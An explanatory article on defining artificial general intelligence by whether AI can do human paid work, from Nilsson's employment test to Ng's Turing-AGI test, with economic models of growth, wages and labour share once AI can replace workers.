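# Replacing human workers as a test for artificial general intelligence

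## What is the worker-replacement test, and who proposed it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would match or surpass people at most or all intellectual tasks. A chess program or a spam filter, by contrast, does one thing. The term spread among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some of them felt that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and had lost sight of broadly capable machines, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts. They did not agree on what would count as achieving AGI, and researchers still don't. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the apparent agreement about AGI an illusion, because people use the same term for different goals, which hides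 their disagreement.

A worker-replacement test is any definition or test under which AI counts as AGI once it can do the paid work of humans at a stated quality and cost. Such tests avoid the argument about what intelligence is. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but it took another forty years for somebody to propose paid work as the test itself.

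### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work, a job is the set of tasks one person holds, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. For example, a receptionist at a dental practice answers the telephone, books appointments, checks patients in, takes payments and sends reminders. She also chases the laboratory for a late crown, decides whom to squeeze in when somebody rings in pain, warns the dentist that the next patient is terrified, and shows the temp how the filing works. These nine tasks make up her job. Her occupation, receptionist, also includes people who work at hotel desks and law firms, whose tasks only partly overlap with hers.

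How much work has been automated depends on whether we count tasks, hours or jobs. Suppose software takes over the bookings, payments and reminders from a receptionist at a practice. It now does a third of her tasks, which took perhaps half of her hours, but it hasn't replaced her job because the practice still needs somebody at the desk for the rest.

It also matters whether "can do the work" means that automation is feasible or that it has been adopted. Automation is feasible when AI could do the work at the stated quality and cost, and adopted when employers actually use AI to do it. At the dental practice, automation may be feasible but not adopted because patients like the receptionist, the records system is too old to connect to anything, or the owner has never looked into the alternatives.

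Most versions of the test also assume one-for-one replacement, in which an AI system takes the place of one worker while the job and the organisation around it stay the same. Technology doesn't usually enter the workplace this way. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, notes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. The dental practice, for instance, could move its bookings online and do away with the desk.

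### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked in AI for most of the field's history, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" Under the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine passes if human judges who converse with it by text cannot reliably tell it from a person. Nilsson had long been interested in how intelligent machines would affect employment. His *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) set out the dispute over whether machines capable of reasoning, judgment and perception would put people out of work.

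Both tests are practical, in that neither depends on how a machine works inside, but they reward different abilities. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that Nilsson cared only whether a program could do the useful things that humans do, not whether it could pass for a human. A program that chats charmingly but cannot process an invoice might do well on Turing's test, yet it would do badly on Nilsson's.

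To pass Nilsson's test, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Nilsson printed a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). The sample included computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor, so passing would require manual and caring work as well as desk work. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and he responded by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

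Nilsson amended the rule later in the article, as described in *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. He at first wrote of programs performing jobs, but then proposed testing only whether programs could perform them (feasible automation, in the terms above), regardless of whether anyone had automated them (adoption). This was partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did, and a job that vanishes because nobody wants the product is no evidence about AI. Nilsson kept to this position in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a history of the field, where he wrote that human-level AI implies, at least, knowing how to build machines that can do what we now pay humans to do.

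Nilsson did not settle how anyone would administer the test. MIRI suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence in the United States. MIRI conceded that this would be a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. The proposal would also run into a difficulty that Davis describes. People designed these exams to distinguish between human candidates, and assumed that every candidate would share the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner would need to check that a machine recognises a child in a Halloween costume as a child, which is unnecessary with a human candidate.

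### The requirement that the machine can learn

Taken alone, Nilsson's scoring rule has a loophole. Engineers could write one program for washing dishes, another for proofreading, and so on for all 1,500 jobs in the job bank. The fraction of jobs that machines can do would approach one, even though each program could do only one job.

In his 2005 article, Nilsson argued against special-purpose systems and in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Such a system would begin with a limited (though still extensive) set of built-in abilities, which had to include the ability to improve through learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the passage at length.

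He had held this view for at least ten years. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, contrasted programs with general, humanlike competence with "performance programs", which are skilled in only one area. The general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. A year later he posed a challenge that in retrospect resembles an early work trial. Builders had to produce a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. The occupants would know what sensors and arms the robot had, and could ask it for anything that seemed reasonable given those. The robot could learn from instruction and training, but nobody could reprogram it, and it had to work for a year without returning to the factory. Nilsson did not think any builder could anticipate every request, so the robot would have to learn some of its tasks in the building.

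The earliest version of the worker-replacement test included learning in Nilsson's account of what researchers should build, but not in his rule for scoring the result. He also said that if human-level AI exists, then machines could do most of the tasks that humans perform for pay. He did not make the separate claim that machines which can do those tasks must have human-level intelligence. In his 2008 slides he listed game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition and other skills that researchers had programmed one at a time, and asked, without giving an answer, whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI.

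AGI researchers soon took up Nilsson's statement. The article by Adams and colleagues grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where the participants wanted to draw a roadmap to AGI but found they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. They thought general intelligence in humans was so varied that measuring it comprehensively and in fine detail in machines was practically impossible. They settled for what they called a pragmatic goal, and quoted Nilsson for it.

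Adams and colleagues therefore used the same standard of success as Nilsson, but spelled out the learning it requires. They adapted a list of requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray. The system must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, learn incrementally as it works, and exist over the long term, not only for the length of a demonstration. Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was their example of a system that falls short. Engineers would have had to reprogram it significantly to use its technology in insurance or call-centre support. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they meet a new kind of task.

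### OpenAI's Charter

The best-known version of the test comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI's definition clearly resembles Nilsson's test, but nearly every term has changed. OpenAI requires machines to outperform people, whereas Nilsson wanted them to do jobs acceptably. The definition replaces his list of jobs with "most economically valuable work", without specifying whether to count tasks, jobs, hours or wages, which (as with the receptionist) can give quite different totals. "Highly autonomous" excludes software that needs a person to check each step. The plural "systems" allows for a large collection of specialised programs, and the definition neither requires any of them to learn nor mentions cost. Passing would mean, roughly, that machines working largely on their own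 do more than half of all paid work better than people, however that is measured.

OpenAI has not always kept to this wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) restates the company's mission and uses the term AGI without defining it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new document as more concerned with the present than the Charter was.

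The Charter does not exclude physical work, but much of the later discussion does, apparently because robotics has progressed slowly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean the mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which excludes jobs such as roofer's helper and dishwasher.

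### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, defined AGI in terms of the work people do at computers in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, summarises the essay's idea of AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The essay's opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, describes it more vividly as a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, and does any job that a person could do on a computer. It messages its colleagues, uses the company's software, and can work alone for weeks to complete a big project.

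Aschenbrenner arrived at this picture by asking what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, lacked. He thought it had the raw ability to do a fair part of many people's jobs, but was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and had not read the company's documents or met the team. Such a hire is of little use until they have had a few weeks to learn the job. He called this lack of context the "onboarding problem" and thought engineers might solve it by giving the model a very large amount of company material to read.

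GPT-4 also could not work on long tasks. Aschenbrenner estimated that it could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. A project of several months would take millions of tokens. Finally, it could not use a computer as an employee does, with video calls, shared documents and ordinary applications.

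Aschenbrenner gave two standards for AGI that cover very different amounts of work. He first wrote of automating basically all cognitive jobs, by which he meant all jobs that people could do remotely, and he allowed that robotics might take longer. A few paragraphs later, he described AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is one fairly small occupation. He thought this would be enough because automated researchers would then solve whatever problems remained. A reader checking whether AGI in his sense has arrived needs to know which standard applies.

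### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

At the start of 2026, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). Of all the versions, it comes closest to a procedure that someone could carry out. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled human professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a work experience that lasts several days and does not reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

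The secrecy is meant to keep developers from tuning their models to the test, as they do, at least indirectly, with the usual AI benchmarks, whose content they know beforehand. A fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of what intelligence involves. Ng wanted to let judges ask anything, as Turing had, but without requiring the machine to imitate a human. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that put the Turing test into practice, simulated typing errors had helped programs fool the judges, even though such errors have little to do with intelligence.

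Ng did not specify how many judges, jobs or days a proper trial would need. One pass in one call centre would show that a system can learn call-centre work. Inferring general intelligence from that pass depends on the judge having been free to pick another job, and the inference is much stronger if several judges pick very different jobs.

### The choices in every version

Whoever writes a worker-replacement test has to make at least eight choices. Many authors make some of them silently.

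- Which workers the machine has to match: average ones, skilled ones or the best. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* contains the complaint that "anything a human can do" is a standard for geniuses, since it covers everything Einstein could do. One commenter there suggests the median human after a month of training.
- What share of work the machine has to cover, and whether to count it in tasks, jobs, hours or wages.
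- Whether physical work counts.
- How good the work has to be. "Acceptable", "as good as a skilled human" and "better than humans" are three different standards.
- What the work may cost. A system that costs ten times a salary may be able to do a job, but few employers will buy it. Katja Grace and her collaborators, in a survey definition which the reference entry *Artificial intelligence* quotes, require machines to be cheaper than human workers as well as better.
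- How much human supervision the machine may have.
- How long the trial lasts. An exam takes hours, Ng's trial takes days, and Nilsson's office robot had to last a year. Some failings only come out with time.
- Whether feasible automation is enough, or whether employers must have adopted it.

The table sets two of the versions against this list.

| Choice | OpenAI's Charter | Ng's Turing-AGI Test |
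|---|---|---|
| Which workers | "Humans", with no level given | A skilled human |
| Share of work | "Most" economically valuable work, unit not given | Whatever job the judge sets |
| Physical work | Not excluded | Excluded; all work goes through a computer |
| Quality | Better than humans | As good as a skilled human |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated |
| Supervision | Little ("highly autonomous") | Training and feedback, as for a new employee |
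| Length of trial | No trial | Several days |
| Feasible or adopted | Apparently feasible | Feasible |

A hypothetical company trains a system on records of millions of people at work. In occupations that account for 60 per cent of all wages, the system does the work better than the people who do it now, without supervision. Its builders stopped training it on the day of release. It follows the instructions it is given and retains nothing from one day to the next. This system is AGI under the Charter because it is highly autonomous and outperforms humans at most work, if work is measured by wages.

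Then a judge gives the frozen system Ng's test. She invents a parcel insurer with claims rules that don't appear in any manual. She trains the candidates on Monday, corrects their mistakes on Tuesday, and changes one of the rules on Wednesday. By Thursday a skilled human has learned all of this, but the frozen system fails because it has retained none of the rules or corrections.

Conversely, a system that can learn any desk job as well as a skilled human, but no better, would pass Ng's test and fail a test that requires it to "outperform" humans. The versions therefore cannot be ranked from easy to hard, and a claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive by a certain year, is difficult to assess until the speaker says which version they mean.

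### Two purposes

Some of these disagreements come from carelessness, but others reflect different ideas of what the test is for. In his history of the field, Nilsson discusses an objection from Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers who rejected human-level AI as a goal. They pointed out that there are already plenty of humans and well-proven ways of making more. Nilsson replied that researchers would continue anyway, because the prospect of replacing people with cheaper AI systems would be irresistible. He added that people who want to understand how the human brain works will go on building computational models of what it does.

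The worker-replacement test has a similar division of purposes. It can be used to detect general intelligence, with paid work as a convenient supply of varied and demanding problems. The tester should then require a single system to learn unfamiliar jobs, but can mostly ignore the price, since being expensive to run doesn't make a system less intelligent. The training period would be more informative than the finished work for those who define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet does.

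The test may instead mark the point at which AI transforms the economy. That depends on how much of the work machines can do, at what cost and with how much supervision, and on whether employers use them. It doesn't matter whether one general system or thousands of narrow programs do the work. Nilsson's educable systems and Ng's trial are better suited to detecting general intelligence, while the Charter's wording is closer to an economic marker. Aschenbrenner's remote worker has to serve both purposes. It counts as general because it can step into any remote job, and he expected it to matter economically because companies could adopt it without first reorganizing how they work.

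## Why would replacing workers be the milestone that matters?

The worker-replacement test can mark an economic turning point only if replacing workers would change the economy more than earlier automation did. The argument that it would starts from what limits production. Economies produce goods and services with labour and capital, which includes machines, buildings and software, and labour is the larger input. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in June 2026, put the labour share (the share of income paid as wages) at about 60 per cent. Imas found it surprising that the share was still that high after the Industrial Revolution and all the automation since.

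Capital can grow quickly because people can build more of it. A bakery can buy another oven within a month. The number of workers grows slowly because a person takes about twenty years to raise and train, and nobody can copy an experienced baker. If the bakery keeps buying ovens but has only four bakers, the second oven helps a lot, but the tenth stands idle.

Anyone with enough chips and electricity can run more copies of a piece of software. An AI that could fully replace a bakery's bakers, given a robot body, would make labour something that factories produce, and the bakery could buy bakers as well as ovens. Across the economy, some of the extra output would pay for more AI workers and machines, which would produce still more output.

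Trammell told Patel that in a sense nobody has completely automated anything yet, because people still add much of the value earlier in the supply chain, for example by making the machines that do the final step. Across the whole supply chain, capital earns only about half of the income from American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable.

Some historical evidence suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving the machines that do the old ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, asked what would have happened if the US private business sector had automated no new tasks after 1950, while its existing kinds of machine kept improving. They estimate that it would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023. The estimate is rough because they used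 ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

### Cunningham's example

*Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft by Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, quantifies the argument. Cunningham defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. This is much stricter than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. He imagines 100 million AIs, each equivalent to one human worker, because about that many top-end AI chips (measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents) are likely to exist in 2030. He assumes that all of the AIs are in the United States and that their number doubles every year.

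He then uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard textbook formula. With a labour share of two thirds, it is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Cunningham writes that doubling labour each year would raise GDP by a third each year, but this is a slip. Doubling L while K stays fixed multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, which is a rise of 59 per cent.

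Total labour would less than double in the early years, because the number of human workers stays the same. The United States has roughly 170 million workers, so adding 100 million AIs makes 270 million. A year later there would be 200 million AIs and a total of 370 million, which is 37 per cent more labour and about 23 per cent more output. By the fifth year the AIs would far outnumber the people, and output would grow by about 54 per cent.

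Capital would grow too. Suppose people invest a fifth of output, capital starts at three times annual output, and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. An economy whose labour doubles every year then grows by about 60 per cent in the first year and 90 per cent in the ninth. So Cunningham's conclusion that GDP would soon roughly double every year holds despite the slip, provided the number of AIs keeps doubling. He also expects faster technological progress, because many of the AIs could do research, although land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

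The assumption that one chip can do the work of one person is a guess, but it matters far less than the assumption that AIs can do every task. If each AI worker needed ten chips, the example would start with ten million AIs, and yearly doubling would make up the difference in a little over three years.

### Restrepo's model

Cunningham treats all labour as one kind of work. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy with many kinds of work and a limited amount of computing power (compute). In this model, AGI has arrived when, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute could replace an hour of human labour. Automating all work is then feasible, but firms may still employ people for some of it because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

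Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot grow indefinitely unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and defending the country. The economy can keep growing without supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality, design and, he suggests, academic economics.

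Suppose that compute keeps growing but only people produce energy. AI does more and more of everything else while the energy supply stays the same, so each extra unit becomes more valuable. At some point it becomes worthwhile to move compute into energy production. The same happens with every other bottleneck, and in the end AI works on all of them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

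Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialise in whatever they are relatively best at, even if AI is better at everything. Restrepo's reasoning is that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the large one ends up producing both goods and setting their relative price. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, but the supply of people no longer limits how much gets done.

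If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the amount of compute that it would take to replace all human labour, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, labour and compute multiply each other, so more of one is of limited use without the other. Afterwards they simply add up, and output grows as fast as compute does. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, though Restrepo finds no explosion to infinite growth unless compute itself explodes.

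An hour of human work is then worth what the compute to replace it would cost. If replacing the dental receptionist with compute would cost $15 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay her more than that. Her wage does not fall to zero, because compute is scarce and has other uses, but it stops rising as the economy grows. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, 10^21 for all existing computers and 10^54 for what might be possible in the long run. Eight billion brains would perform at least 8 × 10^25, so on these figures human labour would still supply almost all of today's computing power. The labour share would collapse only after compute expanded enormously, or if AI needed far less compute than a brain to do the same work, and the model does not predict when that would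 happen.

A falling labour share need not make workers poorer. Restrepo argues that total wages could not fall below their pre-AGI level, since a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. He acknowledges that this fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. The argument also applies only to total wages, so people with particular skills could still earn less.

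Restrepo's account of the transition gives the best reason to treat full replacement as a threshold. Suppose compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. Workers who lose one task move to their remaining tasks, where their pay can rise because those tasks now limit output. Once AI can do the last task that uses their skill, they have no other task to move to, and their wage drops at once to the cost of the compute that would replace them. If compute is scarce, the same change is gradual, and a tester would struggle to name the year it happened.

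### When some work still needs people

Cunningham and Restrepo both assume that AI can do everything. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker can do only work done on a computer, and this makes a large difference.

Divide all work into remote work (R) and physical work (N), give them equal weight, and suppose that output is their harmonic mean:

Y = 2RN / (R + N)

If R and N both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much remote labour raises output to about 1.82, and a hundred times as much to about 1.98. Even unlimited remote labour at most doubles output, because the number of people available to lay bricks and drive lorries is still limited.

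The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. The table shows how output changes at three elasticities if physical labour stays fixed and the two kinds of work start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the remote labour | With 100 times | With unlimited remote labour |
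|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* applies the same kind of formula to the United States. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. With that weight and an elasticity of one half, unlimited remote labour would raise output by only about 50 per cent. In the pessimistic scenario, output roughly doubles because half of the displaced remote workers are assumed to move into physical work. If the doubling took a decade, growth would exceed 7 per cent a year, which is very fast for a rich country. In the optimistic scenario, with an elasticity of 10, the economy grows more than tenfold.

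The article considers the optimistic scenario more likely, partly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. This is weak evidence for such a high elasticity, because the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and an accountant who can work from home still can't stand in for a bricklayer. Better evidence comes from a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled labour substitute for each other. Most of the estimates lie between 1 and 3, and the true value may be nearer 4 after a correction for publication bias. But they come from modest changes in the mix of workers, and the elasticity could be much lower after a hundredfold increase in one kind of labour.

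Jones and Tonetti extend the pessimistic case to all tasks, assuming an elasticity of substitution below one between them. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their simulations, growth accelerates slowly as automation spreads and explodes only if the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. If he is right, a system could satisfy the Charter by outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work long before growth changed much.

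In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) thinks this kind of model leaves out what is new about AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but real companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding a third input, digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Digital workers would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the work involved, so his proposal also depends on how completely they can replace human workers.

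### Objections to the growth argument

Most economists forecast much slower growth than Cunningham's example implies. He answers several of their likely objections in his draft.

Output could grow quickly even if companies take decades to adopt AI. Cunningham supposes that actual output closes only about 3.5 per cent of its gap with potential output each year, so half of any fixed gap remains after twenty years. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its original level after five years, and 3.5 per cent of the gap is then more than the economy's entire original output. Actual output therefore more than doubles by the end of the fifth year. With the corrected growth rate of 59 per cent and no new capital, this happens in the sixth year.

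The weakness in this reply is that it assumes adoption is proportional to unused potential, with no limit on how much new activity companies can set up each year. If the pace depends instead on how many power stations builders can finish or how many firms can reorganise in a year, more unused potential would speed up adoption much less.

Regulation could also hold output back. Cunningham replies that as potential output grew, the rules would have to bind more tightly, and the reward for evading them would also grow. This seems plausible for ordinary licensing rules, but it is less convincing for decisions that people want a person to make on principle. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists these "moral limits" as one of three reasons why some paid work would remain even if machines could do everything. If a country required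 a human judge in every commercial dispute, and commerce depended on settling disputes, the law would make judges a weak link.

Cunningham rules out human bottlenecks by definition. He assumes that AI can do everything people do, so if some human task still limits production, AGI in his sense has not arrived. That is a fair reply for his own definition, but not for definitions that require AI to do only most work or only remote work.

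Another objection is that companies can already hire people over the internet in countries with low wages, yet this accounts for a small part of the economy. If remote labour were about to transform production, one might expect companies to buy more of it now. Cunningham used to make this argument at OpenAI. He now thinks the difference lies in the quality of the labour, since many people do their whole job over the internet and earn a great deal. His reply is reasonable, but it means that an AI would have to match these well-paid employees, who know their company and its customers, and not just freelancers hired by the hour. Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg have also modelled how organisations affect whether an AI that matches a worker can replace that worker.

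### The preference for human service

People may want other people to serve them even when a machine would do the job as well. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, uses waiters as an example. Restaurants have had the technology to automate ordering for over a decade, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect the number to fall by only 1 per cent over the next decade. The example slightly overstates the preference for human service, because a tablet takes orders and payments but does not carry plates.

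In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. He expects spending and jobs to move there as automated goods get cheaper, much as workers moved from farms to factories and offices. He also described to Patel an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When the experimenters said there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made print did not change. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

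Even a mild preference of this kind could in theory keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers a consumer whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the amount of goods that machines provide and L the amount of human service. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. But once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, doubling them again adds almost nothing, while human service is as scarce as ever. Consumers then spend more and more of their income on people, and the labour share rises towards 100 per cent.

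Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in practice, because people keep inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400, unable to foresee later inventions, might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers. Human service also takes the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Imas has pointed to what very rich people buy today as a guide to future spending. In a published exchange with Imas, Trammell objected that the budget of a rich person in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now.

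The growth argument is mostly unaffected by who is right about the labour share. Cunningham points out that a preference for human teachers and therapists changes who receives the income, while the output of everything else can keep doubling. Fully automating the production of other goods could therefore transform the economy and still leave many people in work.

### Is AGI labour or capital?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AGI does not fit neatly into the usual economic categories. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), he sets out two principles with long records of success. When the population grows, the newcomers find productive things to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run. When demand for a manufactured product grows, manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls. AGI would be labour, because it could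 found companies and learn new trades, but it would also be a manufactured product, because factories could make the chips and robots it runs on. The two principles therefore conflict, since the first implies that AGI's price would stay high and the second that it would fall.

Byrnes answers that the price would never settle. Manufacturers would profit from making more AGI whenever it was expensive, and the AIs would find profitable new things to do whenever it was cheap. Supply and demand would both keep rising, and the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. Most economists reject such growth rates because nobody has ever seen them, but Byrnes argues that they cannot do so and keep both of the other principles. He thinks they overlook the conflict partly because the word "capital" leads them to picture AGI as something like a lathe, which makes its operator more productive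 but cannot start a rival firm.

Some economists agree with him. Economics professor Jakub Growiec proposes dividing the factors of production into hardware, which does physical work and includes human muscles and machines, and software, which processes information and includes brains and programs. An economist who favours the same framework says in a comment on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that publishing papers on transformative AI is a nightmare.

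Commenters on Byrnes's post questioned how much of a contradiction there is. One pointed out that a price is "high" or "low" only relative to something else. A chip could earn more than it costs to run and still be worth a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy. Another argued that AI would affect different labour markets at different speeds, so no single race between supply and demand would determine what people earn.

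Recent models also rely less on the two categories than Byrnes suggests. Restrepo, like Jones and Tonetti, lets machines and people substitute perfectly for each other within any task that machines can do, so it makes no difference there whether AI counts as labour or capital. Restrepo's model also gives compute a definite price at every moment, even though its quantity grows without end. However, he takes the growth of compute as given, so he leaves out the loop at the centre of Byrnes's argument, in which AIs design and build the chips that run more AIs.

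Byrnes also objects to using GDP to judge how much AI has changed the world. If software and medical advice became almost free while regulation kept housing expensive, measured growth might stay modest even as daily life changed a great deal. Trammell made a related point in an interview with Epoch AI, saying that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate it by comparing the prices of goods over time, which is difficult when many of the goods are new.

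## If an AI matches the average worker, will it replace workers?

An AI could equal the average person on individual tests and still be outcompeted by an ordinary company. Most of the growth arguments above count an AI that equals a worker as one more worker, but employers rarely need an average worker. They need a group of people who can together do everything a product requires. Copies of a single AI model all have the same weaknesses, so they can't make up for one another's weaknesses the way members of a good team usually do.

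In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build an economic model around this point that distinguishes competence from coordination. Competence is skill at particular kinds of work, such as coding or writing, and it raises what each member of a firm produces, whatever the firm's size. Coordination is the ability to work with others. It determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the gains from dividing up the work.

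### Fourteen people and an AI

Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer has the reverse, and a coordinator has 1 at both. Coders and writers score 0.75 for coordination, and coordinators score 0.97. Products need both code and text, so a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill, which stays close to the weaker of the two. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 2 × 9 × 1 / (9 + 1) = 1.8. In a team with equal numbers of coders and writers, both averages are 5, so the team's competence is also 5, even though no member's skills have improved.

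The output of each worker in a firm is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

where L is now the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and k is their average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of having more colleagues. It shrinks as the firm grows, as long as k is below 1, so output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − k) − 1. For coders and writers the best size is six.

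With the coordinators, the best arrangement is two teams of seven, each with three coders, three writers and one coordinator. Competence falls slightly, to 4.43, but average coordination rises to 0.78. Each member then produces

4.43 × 4.62 × 0.635 ≈ 13.0

units. Without AI, a unit sells for 0.30, and competition between firms sets the wage at 4.15 for specialists and 2.41 for coordinators. A coordinator working alone would earn only 0.70, and she would come last on any test of individual skill.

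Now suppose firms can rent any number of copies of an AI at a cost of 1 per copy. Its competence is 1.69, the average of what the fourteen people score alone, and its coordination is 0.78, the human average. Imas and colleagues call an AI at about this level "minimal AGI". Seven copies working together each produce

1.69 × 4.62 × 0.635 ≈ 5

units. The copies coordinate exactly as well as the human team, so the whole difference comes from competence. The seven people cover for one another's weaknesses and the seven copies cannot.

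All fourteen people keep their jobs, but their pay falls. Firms add copies until the price of a unit drops to an AI firm's cost of making it, about 0.20, and what people produce sells at that price too. Specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. A specialist still earns nearly three times what a copy costs because an AI firm would need about 2.9 copies to make up for losing her.

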